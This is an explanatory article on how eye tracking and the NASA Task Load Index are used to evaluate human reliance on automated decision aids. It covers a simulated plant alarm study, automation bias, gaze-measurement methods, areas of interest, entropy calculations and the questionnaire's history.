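# Eye tracking and the NASA Task Load Index in evaluating automated decision aids

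## What these studies measure, and why

Researchers use eye tracking and the NASA Task Load Index to study how people work with automated decision aids. A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, warning, score or highlighted region but leaves the decision to them. For example, some aids warn air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close, and others alert doctors when a prescription looks wrong. An eye tracker uses small cameras to record where a person looks and for how long. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire on which people rate, on six scales, how demanding a task was. Many evaluations add the System Usability Scale (SUS), a questionnaire that uses ten statements about a piece of software to score its usability from 0 to 100. Researchers use these instruments because the obvious measures, accuracy and speed, leave out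 most of what happens while a person is reaching a decision.

### An alarm in a simulated plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) had volunteers, most of them students, operate a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing into the tank while a pump keeps feeding the plant, so the pressure drops, and the tank can implode if nobody acts. The operator has a support panel with a list of alarms, written procedures and a production graph. One group also had a suggestion box in the corner of the panel. In this scenario, the box displays a recommendation to switch the nitrogen valve to manual and set the flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

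Participants with the box took an average of 107 seconds to switch the valve to manual, compared with 276 seconds for those without it, so the aid appears clearly successful on speed. Times and settings don't show whether an operator checked the suggestion, however. If two operators both switch the valve at 107 seconds and enter 5.6, one may have read the suggestion, looked at the pressure reading and found the matching step in the procedure, while the other only typed in the suggested number. The difference between them shows only when the box is wrong.

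Total NASA-TLX scores did not differ between the groups, though the aided group reported less frustration. The aided group also scored lower on questions that the researchers asked during the task to see how well participants were following events. According to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, the aided group received these questions immediately after particular actions, while everyone else received them at set times, around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes. This difference in timing could explain some of the gap in scores.

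Gaze recordings from the same experiment give more direct evidence of whether people checked the AI's suggestions. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) presents heat maps, which are brightest where a person looked most. One aided participant kept to the suggestion box, another worked from the written procedures despite having the box, and a third used both, which the researchers interpreted as checking one against the other. A heat map cannot quite prove that, because it adds up where someone looked without showing the order. These participants were also hand-picked, so their heat maps cannot show how common each habit was. The researchers also measured how far the settings people entered differed from the AI's suggested values, and the participant who worked from the procedures strayed further than one who relied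 on the AI. These differences help show who followed the advice, but not whether someone who entered the suggested value had checked it first.

### Attention, awareness and over-reliance

Several terms run through this literature, and researchers do not always keep them apart.

Attention is the limited mental capacity that a person can direct at one thing at the expense of others. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the field of human–computer interaction, traces this view to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who in 1973 described attention as a single pool that people divide among tasks. Christopher Wickens later argued for several pools. For example, a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading and watching the road both require the eyes. By the same reasoning, a suggestion box on a screen competes with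 the pressure gauge for visual attention, but a spoken suggestion would not.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system and what will happen next. Researchers usually divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. In the tank scenario, the operator perceives that the pressure is dropping, understands that the nitrogen has stopped, and foresees that the tank will implode. An operator can also save the tank by simply entering 5.6, without understanding that the nitrogen has stopped or foreseeing the implosion.

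Usability is how easily people can use software to do what they want. A decision aid's suggestion box is usable if its wording is clear and its button is easy to find, even when the number it suggests is wrong. A good usability score is therefore not evidence that the aid gives good advice.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation calls for. For example, an operator is complacent if they stop looking at the pressure graph after a decision aid has given sound advice all morning. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that develops a questionnaire on the subject, defines complacency more strictly: a person monitors an automated system less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. By this definition, the operator is not complacent until something goes wrong. The looser definition suits eye tracking better because gaze data can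 reveal the neglect before then, although researchers must first decide how much looking would have been enough.

Automation bias is following an aid's wrong advice (a commission error) or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it (an omission error). *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, uses a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a shortcut instead of seeking out and weighing information themselves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both kinds of error in an experiment with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, but errors rose by 86.6% when the software was wrong. Participants whose software failed to flag a dangerous prescription missed 28.7% more errors than participants who had no software.

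*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". An evaluation that only counts how often people agree with the aid does not distinguish misuse from good reliance.

EU law also addresses automation bias. Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act, as it stands on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The requirement does not apply yet. An amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. For AI systems that are high-risk because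 they fall under the product laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 names no test for whether overseers over-rely on a system in practice. A doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a bad alert, so a company that wanted evidence of over-reliance would need to look at behaviour, including how people respond when the system is wrong.

### Mental workload and cognitive load

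Mental workload is roughly how much effort a person needs to reach a given level of performance on a task. Two operators may both rescue the tank, one calmly and one at the limit of what they can manage. The second has less capacity left to deal with another alarm.

Researchers agree on little beyond that rough sense. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 publications and found no universally accepted definition. Babaei and colleagues report that the survey contains 68 different definitions. They also quote an older paper by Xie and Salvendy: "nobody seems to know what mental workload is".

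Babaei and colleagues sort the 68 definitions, most of which do not differ radically, by where they locate the load. Some place it in the task, so a screen with twenty alarms carries more workload than a screen with two, whoever the operator is. Others place it in the person, as the effort a particular operator has to put in, so the same twenty alarms would be a lighter load for a veteran. A smaller group ties it to performance. Wickens, for instance, defined workload as the time a task requires divided by the time available. In the tank scenario, the operator had seven minutes from the first alarm to prevent a pressure switch from activating, so a repair that needs three and a half minutes would give a workload of 0.5. The most cited definitions combine all three approaches, as does the NASA-TLX.

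The choice of what to measure matters especially for decision aids. An aid can reduce a person's effort without changing the task, including its alarms, or it can speed up the result while the person works just as hard. The sentence "the aid reduced workload" therefore means little unless the researcher says whether the task, the effort or the speed of the result changed.

The terms "mental workload" and "cognitive load" come from different fields. Mental workload developed in the 1970s and 1980s in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where researchers initially worried about the load on pilots of automated aircraft. Cognitive load comes from research on learning, above all John Sweller's cognitive load theory, which deals with how much a lesson demands of a learner's limited working memory. Babaei and colleagues complain that human–computer interaction papers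 use the terms interchangeably. A workable convention is to use "workload" for the whole burden of a task, including time pressure and physical effort, and "cognitive load" for the mental part.

### Why an aid can push workload either way

An aid is usually meant to reduce searching. The formaldehyde plant has 80 alarms, each with its own procedure, and some are irrelevant to the problem at hand. Without the suggestion box, the operator has to pick out the relevant alarm, open its procedure and work through the troubleshooting steps before reaching the action to take. The box names the fault and lists only the steps needed.

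But the box also gives the operator more to read. It blinks whenever its suggestion changes, and the operator has to acknowledge the advice before following it. A careful operator will then also open the procedure to see whether it agrees, and so does all the old work plus some new work. Decision aids generally save work partly because people don't check them, but checking is what protects people when the aid is wrong.

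Participants seem to notice the extra work. Abbas and colleagues asked the aided group whether the AI added to their workload, and the ratings tended to be high. People who gave higher ratings also tended to react faster and face fewer alarms, which the researchers called contradictory. Perhaps those who put more work into the AI's suggestions benefited more from them, but correlations within one group of about 25 people cannot show this.

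A lower workload also doesn't guarantee a better result. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid less than about 70 to 75% reliable may leave people worse off than no aid. People often rely on flawed aids anyway, to save mental effort for other tasks. Their workload scores could then improve while their decisions got worse.

Very low workload also causes problems. Pilots of highly automated aircraft spend long periods watching for failures that almost never happen, and people cannot sustain that kind of attention for hours. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes how operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours come to underestimate the chance of a failure and trust the system too much. Mancuso and colleagues (2025) note that aids which do less for operators keep them more aware of the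 process but demand more effort. But according to *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, complacency and automation bias also tend to increase when people are busy, perhaps because accepting the advice is the quickest way to clear a crowded screen.

A drop in the NASA-TLX score has at least two possible causes. The aid may have taken over the searching, or the person may have stopped checking. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between them, which is the main reason to record gaze as well. Longo and colleagues recommend combining self-report, task performance and physiological measures to assess workload more robustly, but found that studies rarely use all three.

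### A typical session

The plant experiment gives a fair idea of what taking part in such a study is like. Amazu and colleagues describe the full version, which had 92 participants in four groups with different kinds of support.

Participants read an information sheet, sign a consent form and are then trained. In one study, an instructor scored each person from 1 to 5 on basic skills such as changing a value, acknowledging an alarm, finding the right procedure and, where relevant, using the aid. Without that step, participants might look at the suggestion box for a long time only because they had never seen one before. Researchers also have to choose how much to reveal in training. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* describes an experiment in which eleven participants got handouts and a video tutorial, and before each task the screen showed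 them which variable would be disturbed and what control action would fix it. Their gaze probably reveals more about how people carry out a known remedy than about how they find one.

The researchers then calibrate the eye tracker. The participant looks at one or more targets in known positions while the cameras record the eyes, and the software matches the recordings to the targets to work out where later glances land. If calibration is poor, a look at the alarm list can be recorded as a look at the panel beside it. In the plant study, participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and put both on some minutes early so that the researchers could record a baseline. Abbas and colleagues used the period before the first critical alarm as the baseline. They divided each person's later eye measurements by that person's baseline, because people differ a good deal in how they look at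 a screen even when nothing is happening.

The trials consisted of three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each, during which participants answered questions about their situation awareness. These questions interrupt the task and may remind people to look at things they had been ignoring.

After each scenario, participants had about ten minutes for a break and questionnaires, including the NASA-TLX. They rated each scenario right after finishing it so that the next one wouldn't blur their memory of it. Studies usually leave questions about the software as a whole until the end, and many use the SUS for these. The plant researchers instead asked their own questions, on topics such as trust, helpfulness and how important it was to check the AI's suggestions against the procedures.

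Many sessions end with a short interview. The researcher may replay part of the gaze recording and ask what the person was thinking then. An operator who stared at the suggestion box for ten seconds may have been studying it, doubting it or waiting for it to change, and asking is often the only way to find out. Some sessions don't produce usable data, and the gaps are often in the eye tracking. In the plant study, participants 1 to 20 have no eye-tracking recordings.

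## Measuring attention across areas of the screen

An eye tracker films the eye many times a second. Software turns each image into a point on the screen, groups the points into looks, and adds up the looks that land on an area such as the alarm list. Researchers make choices at almost every step, often by leaving the software on its default settings, and some of these choices can reverse a finding.

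### From a picture of the eye to a point on the screen

Most current trackers shine invisible infrared light at the eye. The light leaves a small bright reflection on the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye, and a camera films both this reflection and the pupil. When the eye turns, the pupil moves across the image much more than the reflection does, so the software can work out the direction of gaze from the position of the pupil's centre relative to the reflection. Infrared also makes the reflection easy to tell apart from other light in the room, according to *Eye-Tracking for the Evaluation of Command and Control Interfaces* (Antblad and Råbe Isaksen, 2024), a master's thesis written with the defence company Saab.

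The eyeball points in a slightly different direction from where the person is looking. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* that this difference varies between people and matches no visible feature of the eye, so software cannot work it out from an image of the eye. The software gets this information from calibration, in which the participant looks at up to 13 targets. In a validation afterwards, the participant looks at another set of targets, and the researcher checks how far the recorded gaze falls from each one. Clear instructions and a few practice runs may reduce this error more than buying a tracker with better specifications.

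Even a good calibration can become inaccurate when glasses slip down the nose or people shift in their chairs. A less obvious cause is that the centre of the pupil moves slightly as the pupil widens or narrows. The software records this as a change of gaze even though the eye has not turned, and the error can reach several degrees. Nyström and colleagues therefore advise keeping the light the same during calibration and testing. A white document that opens on a dark control panel could cause the same error halfway through a task.

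### Degrees, centimetres and pixels

Researchers state these errors in degrees of visual angle, which express how large something is as seen from the eye. The angle depends on the object's width and its distance:

visual angle = 2 × arctan(width ÷ (2 × distance))

On a monitor with pixels 0.233 mm wide, 50 pixels span 50 × 0.233 = 11.65 mm. Seen from 60 cm, that width has a visual angle of 2 × arctan(11.65 ÷ 1,200), or about 1.1 degrees. The angle grows to about 1.3 degrees if the person leans in to 50 cm, and falls to slightly less than 1 degree at 70 cm. For this monitor at 60 cm, one degree is roughly 1 cm or 45 pixels.

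### How good the recording is

Accuracy is how close the recorded gaze is to the true gaze, and precision is how tightly repeated measurements cluster. Suppose an operator looks steadily at the centre of the alarm list. The tracker is precise but inaccurate if the recorded points form a tight cluster 1 cm to the right, and accurate but imprecise if they scatter widely around the centre. Averaging many points reduces scatter but does not remove a constant offset.

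Commercial screen-based trackers are usually accurate to about 0.5 degrees, or 22 pixels on the monitor above, for cooperative adults after a good calibration. Some trackers need no individual calibration, and Nyström and colleagues cite one with an average error of 4 degrees across 367 people, which is about 4 cm on the screen. Accuracy also tends to be better in the middle of the screen than towards the edges, so the average error for the whole screen may understate the error for an aid panel in the corner.

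Precision varies more between trackers. For remote trackers, which film the eyes from a distance, the typical jump from one sample to the next ranges from 0.03 to 1.03 degrees. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments*, a 2021 tutorial, warns that attempts to reproduce the precision manufacturers advertise for some trackers have failed.

An eye tracker's sampling rate is the number of measurements it takes per second, ranging from about 30 to 2,000 hertz (Hz). At 30 Hz, it takes a measurement every 33 milliseconds. People usually rest their eyes on a spot for more than 100 milliseconds, so three measurements close together are enough to show that someone looked at a panel. Measuring the speed of eye movements requires 200 to 300 Hz. *From zero to lab*, a guide to building a psychology laboratory, recommends at least 200 Hz for general cognitive studies. That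 is sensible for a laboratory that hasn't decided what it will study, but a lower rate is enough if a team only needs to know which of four panels an operator was looking at.

Some measurements are always missing. People blink about 20 times a minute for 150 to 400 milliseconds each, so Nyström and colleagues expect blinks alone to remove up to about 10% of the data. (Researchers also use blinks and pupil size as signs of cognitive load.) Mascara, drooping eyelids and looking away from the tracker remove more. The tracker's log can also understate the loss. If a 100 Hz tracker delivers 90 valid measurements in a second and no invalid ones, its log shows no loss, although 10% of the data never arrived.

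### Screen-mounted trackers, glasses and webcams

Eye trackers are most accurate when a chin and forehead rest holds the head still. This suits reading experiments but not an operator who has to turn between two monitors. A tracker mounted below the screen lets people move within a limited space in front of it and still measures gaze position on the screen directly.

Eye-tracking glasses, such as those in the formaldehyde plant study, let people move freely. A second camera on the glasses films the scene in front of the wearer, and the glasses record gaze as a position in that video. When the wearer's head moves, the alarm list moves to another part of the picture, so researchers have to work out where the gaze point falls on the screen. Hooge, Nyström and colleagues (2026), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 6*, cite a study in which annotating one minute of recording by hand took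 nine minutes. Researchers can instead stick printed black-and-white markers around the monitor. Software finds the markers in the video and uses them to convert the gaze point into screen coordinates.

Eye-tracking glasses also lose accuracy when they move. Nyström and colleagues describe tests in which some models became several degrees less accurate when the wearer talked or made faces. Newer models did better, with most errors below 3 degrees when people walked, skipped and jumped while looking at a fixed target. But an error of 3 degrees is about 3 cm on a monitor 60 cm away, enough to record a glance at a trend graph as a glance at the panel beside it.

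Webcams are the cheapest option and let people take part from home. They have no infrared lamp, so the software has to estimate gaze from an ordinary picture of the face, often with a neural network trained on many pictures of eyes. *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards* compares one such system with the EyeLink 1000, a widely used laboratory tracker. Head movement is a particular difficulty at home, and one webcam method that Nyström and colleagues quote uses a "virtual chinrest", which tracks the head and interrupts the trial when the person drifts from their starting position. This is acceptable in a picture-viewing task, but an interruption would ruin a simulated plant emergency.

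### How software finds fixations

When people look at a screen, their eyes rest on one spot and then jump to another, about three to five times a second. The rests are called fixations and the jumps are called saccades. People see clearly only in a small area around the point where they are looking, and take in very little during a saccade, so most analyses count fixations. The tracker outputs only positions and times, so software is needed to identify which of them belong to a fixation.

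One common method is the velocity threshold, known as I-VT. *eSEE-d*, a paper on recognising emotions from eye movements, gives the steps:

1. Calculate the speed of the eye between each measurement and the next.
2. Label every measurement below a set speed as part of a fixation, and the rest as saccades. The paper uses 45 degrees per second.
3. Join neighbouring fixation measurements into one fixation, and place it at their average position.
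4. Discard fixations that are too short, in this case under 55 milliseconds.

The main alternative is the dispersion threshold, or I-DT, which ignores speed and looks at how far the points spread. *Review and Evaluation of Eye Movement Event Detection Algorithms* gives the usual formula for the spread D of the points in a short window of time:

D = [max(x) − min(x)] + [max(y) − min(y)]

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical positions. The software starts with a window as long as the shortest fixation it will accept, usually 100 to 200 milliseconds. If D is below the threshold, usually 0.5 to 1 degree, the points form a fixation, and the software adds points until D exceeds the threshold. Otherwise it moves the window along by one point and tries again. Suppose the points in a window span 0.3 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. D is then 0.7 degrees, so the software counts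 a fixation at a threshold of 1 degree but not at 0.5, though both settings are within the normal range.

The velocity method is just as sensitive. At 250 Hz, measurements are 4 milliseconds apart, so an eye moving at 45 degrees per second covers 0.18 degrees between them. If noise in the tracker makes the recorded gaze jump by 0.2 degrees, the software calculates a speed of 50 degrees per second and splits the fixation in two, even if the eye was still.

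Many programs repair split fixations by merging those that are close in space and time. *Introducing the kollaR package*, which presents free analysis software, shows an example in which merging fixations less than 1.5 degrees and 200 milliseconds apart reduces six short fixations to three. The paper also describes a hypothetical study in which autistic children make more fixations on faces than other children, but their recordings also have more missing data. The extra fixations might reflect how the children look at faces, or they might be ordinary fixations split by gaps in the data.

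Settings can even change the direction of a result. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* reports work by Shic and colleagues, who measured average fixation duration on faces and on blocks of colour. In the same recordings, fixations were longer on faces when the dispersion threshold was below 3 degrees and longer on the blocks when it was above 3 degrees. Three degrees is more than anyone recommends for adults, so a careful researcher would probably not have encountered this reversal. But readers can't tell from a published average which setting produced it.

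Hooge, Niehorster and colleagues (2022), in *Fixation classification*, studied how the minimum fixation duration and the minimum saccade size affect the results. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, sum up that work as showing that the choice of algorithm matters little if it is sensitive enough, the minimum fixation duration is above 60 milliseconds and the minimum saccade is above 1 degree. However, with that minimum saccade size, glances between things less than a degree apart, such as two neighbouring lines in an alarm list, merge into one fixation.

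Fixations are harder to detect when the person or the display is moving. *Strategies for enhancing automatic fixation detection in head-mounted eye tracking* tested velocity and dispersion methods on recordings from head-worn trackers, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how well they matched fixations labelled by people. The best versions of the two methods tied at 0.80 overall, with 0.90 for static conditions and 0.74 for dynamic ones. When someone follows an aircraft symbol across a radar screen, it isn't clear what should count as a fixation, because the eye is moving but stays on the same object. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the individual gaze measurements that land on the symbol instead of fixations.

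In general, total looking time is also a safer measure than the number of fixations. If noise splits a one-second fixation into three, the count triples while the total time hardly changes.

### Drawing the areas of interest

Researchers relate fixations to parts of the screen, such as the alarm list, by marking out areas of interest (AOIs), which are regions of the display for which they count gaze. An AOI can be a rectangle around a panel or a shape that follows a moving object. The software matches each fixation to the AOI it falls in and labels fixations outside every AOI.

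If an AOI is drawn exactly around an object, tracker error pushes some looks at the object outside it. In their 2026 article on AOIs, Hooge and colleagues recommend a margin at least as wide as the tracker's inaccuracy. They also cite a minimum AOI size of 1 to 1.5 degrees, even for accurate trackers. On the monitor described above, an "acknowledge" button 50 pixels wide measures 1.1 degrees. With an error of 0.5 degrees, or 22 pixels, the button needs a 22-pixel margin on each side, which makes the AOI 94 pixels wide.

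Margins work only if there is space between the areas, because otherwise each margin would cover part of the neighbouring area. For example, if two 50-pixel buttons sit side by side with no gap and the tracker places gaze 22 pixels too far to the right, a look at the exact centre of the left button is still counted correctly, with about 3 pixels to spare. A look slightly further right is counted towards the other button, which makes the left button's total too low and the right button's too high.

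Gaze is harder to assign to individual items in an alarm list. If each line is 20 pixels high, or about 0.45 degrees, an ordinary error of 0.5 degrees shifts the recorded gaze by a whole line. A study with this set-up can show that an operator looked at the list, but not which alarm they read. The researcher can enlarge the text, add space between the lines or settle for one AOI around the whole list. In *A time slice analysis of dentistry students' visual search strategies*, Borchers, Eder and colleagues (2023) similarly combined abnormalities that were very close together on dental X-rays into a single AOI.

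Making every AOI large causes the opposite error, because looks at nearby areas are counted as looks at the target. *How to choose the size of facial areas of interest* simulated people who avoid eye contact by looking at the other person's forehead, about 1.56 degrees from the centre of the eyes. With large AOIs around the eyes, the analysis counted almost all these looks as looks at the eyes, even when the tracker had a good accuracy of 0.5 degrees. With small AOIs, it left out more than 90% of them.

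The best size for an AOI depends partly on how crowded the display is. People can recognise an isolated object without looking straight at it, but similar objects nearby make this harder, an effect called crowding. On a display with a few well-separated panels, Hooge and colleagues recommend making the AOIs as large as possible, because people rarely look at the empty space between them. For crowded displays they give no general size but suggest a test with a capped pen. The experimenter moves the pen slowly away from an object while an observer follows the pen with their eyes and says stop when they can no longer make out the object. Repeating this in several directions gives a rough outline of the area from which people can identify the object.

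If an item on the screen moves or appears partway through a task, its AOI should move or appear with it. For example, if a suggestion box appears only after an alarm, its AOI should start when the box appears. Otherwise, looks at an empty corner will count as looks at the aid. On an air traffic display, the symbols move and their labels overlap. *Designs and Algorithms to Map Eye Tracking Data*, which used data from an air traffic control simulator, found that results differed substantially depending on how the AOIs were defined.

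Since no size is clearly correct, researchers can check a finding by repeating the analysis with slightly larger and smaller areas of interest (AOIs). A finding that disappears when a border moves by 10 pixels is weak. Researchers testing a hypothesis should also set the AOIs before they look at the gaze data, because it is easy to draw a border that happens to include the fixations that support the hypothesis.

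### From looks to numbers

Dwell time is the total time that gaze spends inside an area of interest (AOI), and fixation count is the number of fixations there. Definitions of dwell time vary slightly. Some researchers add up only the fixation durations, while an ISO standard for measuring drivers' glances also includes the saccade leading to the area. Some researchers use "dwell" to mean a single visit. A revisit occurs when gaze returns to an AOI after leaving it.

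Time to first fixation runs from the start of a trial until gaze first lands in the AOI. When an alarm sounds in the middle of a longer scenario, the alarm is the natural starting point. Averages of this measure can mislead because some people never look. The 2025 article by Hooge and colleagues gives an example with 50 participants, in which 22 look at one area after an average of 1.33 seconds and only 12 look at another after an average of 0.7 seconds. The second area seems to draw attention faster only because the average leaves out the 38 people who never looked at it. One solution is to report the time by which half of all participants have looked. Fewer than half look at either area in this example, so a researcher could use 40% instead, a threshold that only the first area reaches.

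Coverage is the share of an image or display that fell within a set distance of where the viewer looked. It suits tasks such as searching an X-ray, where the image has no separate panels. The software draws a circle around each fixation and calculates how much of the image the circles cover together. Doubling the radius quadruples each circle's area, so coverage figures are comparable only between studies that used the same radius.

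Gaze entropy is high when people spread their gaze evenly over the areas and low when they concentrate on one. A transition matrix is a table showing how often gaze moved from each area to each of the others.

### One alarm, worked through

Suppose an operator deals with an alarm for 60 seconds, looking only at the display's four AOIs, and no data are missing. An area that receives a share p of that time contributes −p × log₂(p) bits to the entropy.

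| Area of interest | Dwell time | Share of time | Contribution to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm list | 12 s | 20% | 0.464 |
| Trend graph | 18 s | 30% | 0.521 |
| Procedure | 6 s | 10% | 0.332 |
| Aid panel | 24 s | 40% | 0.529 |
| Total | 60 s | 100% | about 1.85 bits |

The maximum for four areas is log₂(4) = 2 bits, which an operator would reach by spending 15 seconds on each. A score of 1.85 is therefore close to an even spread. An operator who spent 57 seconds on the aid panel and one second on each of the other three areas would score about 0.37.

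Entropy does not depend on which area got which share of the time. If this operator had spent 24 seconds on the procedure and 6 on the aid panel, the score would still be 1.85. The maximum score depends on the number of areas. Without the aid panel there are three areas and the maximum is about 1.58 bits, so an aided group can have higher entropy simply because it has one more area to look at. Dividing each score by its maximum removes this difference in scale and gives 0.92 for this operator.

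In a real recording, the four dwell times add up to less than 60 seconds because blinks, saccades and looks elsewhere take up part of the trial. If these took 6 seconds, then 24 seconds on the aid panel would be 40% of the trial but 44% of the time on the four areas. Either percentage is reasonable as long as the paper states which total it uses.

Suppose the operator made ten visits, with nine moves between areas, in this order: alarm list, aid, graph, aid, graph, aid, procedure, aid, graph, alarm list.

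| From | To alarm list | To trend graph | To procedure | To aid panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm list | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trend graph | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| Procedure | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Aid panel | 0 | 3 | 1 | – |

Five of the nine moves were between the aid panel and the graph. Another operator could look at each area only once and have the same dwell times, and therefore the same entropy. Only the transition matrix distinguishes the two operators. It does not establish whether the first operator was checking the aid against the graph, but it shows the repeated moves that suggest this possibility, which dwell times alone do not show.

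An entropy calculated from the matrix shows how predictable the next move was. From the aid panel, gaze went to the graph three times out of four, which gives 0.81 bits. From the graph, it went to the aid panel two times out of three, which gives 0.92 bits. The other two areas have one departure each and contribute 0 bits. The average, weighted by the number of departures, is about 0.67 bits, compared with 0 for the operator who never went back. Nine moves are far too few for a reliable estimate, so researchers need long trials or have to combine several. Papers also calculate "gaze entropy" in different ways, so a score such as 1.85 or 0.67 means little without its formula.

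### What a look can mean

All these measures describe where the eyes pointed, but researchers mostly want to know about attention, which cameras can't record. According to the eye–mind hypothesis, an older idea, people mentally process whatever they look at. This is a reasonable first guess, but people are known to look at things without processing them and to attend to things they aren't looking at.

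People can attend to something without looking at it, though how much they take in depends on the task. An operator reading a procedure might notice from the corner of their eye that the aid has changed its advice, but would have to look at the suggestion box to read the new number. If gaze never comes near small text, it is fairly safe to conclude that the person didn't read it, which is about the strongest inference that gaze data allow.

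People can also look at something without taking it in. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment by Kundel and Nodine, in which radiologists searched chest X-rays for nodules (small growths). In about 30% of errors, the radiologist's gaze never landed near the nodule. In the other 70% or so, the radiologist had looked at or near the nodule they missed. In about 25% of all errors, gaze came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule but stayed for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers took to mean that the radiologist had failed to recognise it. In the remaining 45%, gaze stayed longer, which they counted as seeing the nodule and judging it wrongly.

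The first of these categories is much more reliable than the other two. A radiologist whose gaze stays for 590 milliseconds is probably in the same state of mind as one whose gaze stays for 610, and the cut-off can't show what either thought. Still, the experiment rules out the simple explanation that radiologists miss nodules because they don't look at them.

Long looks are the most ambiguous, because people look longer at things they like and also at things that are hard to see or understand. Brunyé and colleagues list several influences on the length of a fixation, including the difficulty of the information, its value and the time needed to plan the next saccade. Borchers and colleagues found that students who made longer fixations on abnormalities tended to detect more of them, both early and late in the search. They had expected signs of high mental effort early in the search to go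 with worse results, because those signs would show that a student was struggling.

Researchers can design tasks that reduce this ambiguity, but they can't remove it afterwards with better statistics. Kundel and Nodine knew where each nodule was and what each radiologist had reported, so they could compare every look with a right or wrong answer. Borchers and colleagues had students search each X-ray for 90 seconds without marking anything, then mark the abnormalities in a separate, unrecorded phase. If students had done both at once, a long look at an abnormality might only have meant that they were steering the mouse. Because the search time was fixed, nobody had a higher total just by working more slowly.

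If a decision aid's panels are far apart and the text is small, operators have to look at a panel to read it. A researcher can test whether long looks at a suggestion come from confusion by giving half the participants a clumsily worded version of the same advice. If those participants look longer and answer questions about the suggestion less well, confusion becomes the better explanation. Interviewing participants over a replay of the gaze recording can also help. Antblad and Råbe Isaksen did this and found eye tracking most useful for confirming, explaining or extending what ordinary usability methods had found. That modest role is probably the right one for an evaluation with a dozen participants and a busy screen.

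### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a gaze result only if they know the choices behind it. The main checklist is Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*. It has twelve items for every study:

- the manufacturer and model, the software versions and the type of technology
- the sampling frequency, any restriction on head movement and which eye or eyes the tracker recorded
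- the quantities recorded, with their units and coordinate system
- the lighting in the room
- the calibration, including the targets and the criteria for accepting it
- the measurement uncertainty, the processing steps and the data loss

Studies that give gaze as a position on a monitor should also report the participant's distance from the monitor, which is needed to convert pixels into degrees. Studies that depend on exact timing should report the delays in the system. Studies should list the thresholds for detecting fixations under processing steps. For example, Borchers and colleagues report a 250 Hz tracker, a 13-point calibration, a velocity threshold of 40 degrees per second and a minimum fixation of 50 milliseconds.

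Dunn and colleagues say that an earlier paper, led by Kenneth Holmqvist, laid the guideline's foundation by describing how each item can affect the data. The journal has since retracted that paper (Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). The retraction doesn't invalidate the checklist, because a group of researchers and clinicians proposed 69 items and voted on which to keep. But readers who want the evidence for an item now have to look elsewhere.

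The checklist also has no separate item for AOIs, although their size and position can decide a result. In a 2026 article, Hooge and colleagues ask researchers to report the shape and size of each AOI and how they made it, and to share the AOIs and images together if possible. Studies of aids based on generative AI also need to describe the system. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a 2026 review, asks for the exact model and version, the prompts, the settings and the full output that participants saw. Such a system may word its advice differently each time, and a longer suggestion takes longer to read, whatever the operator thinks of it.

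## The NASA Task Load Index

An eye tracker can record how long an operator looked at the aid panel, but not how demanding the operator found the task. To measure that, researchers usually ask the operator, most often with the NASA-TLX, a six-question survey that takes under a minute to answer. They disagree about how to use the answers, and some doubt that the total score means anything.

### From ten scales to six

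The questionnaire comes from aviation research at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (1988) describes how they built it. They first asked people in a wide range of jobs which of 19 factors were related to workload. Hardly anyone ruled out any factor, so the answers did little to shorten the list.

After some laboratory and simulated-flight studies, Hart and Staveland settled on ten scales. One measured overall workload, and the other nine measured possible components of it: task difficulty, time pressure, the person's own performance, physical effort, mental effort, frustration, stress, fatigue and the type of activity. In 16 experiments, ranging from memory tests to simulated flights, 247 people used these scales to rate what they had just done, producing 3,461 ratings on each scale.

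Hart and Staveland found that task difficulty had the highest correlation with overall workload (0.83), followed by mental effort (0.73). Fatigue (0.40) and type of activity (0.30) had the lowest. Before the experiments, people chose time pressure as the most important component, but it added little to the prediction of overall workload once the other ratings were known. This may be because few of the experiments deliberately varied time pressure.

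They reduced the list in several steps:

- They dropped fatigue and type of activity, which had little to do with overall workload.
- They dropped stress, because it overlapped with frustration and people use the word for many different things.
- They split task difficulty into mental demand and physical demand.
- They merged mental and physical effort into one effort scale, which they admitted was "an arbitrary decision".
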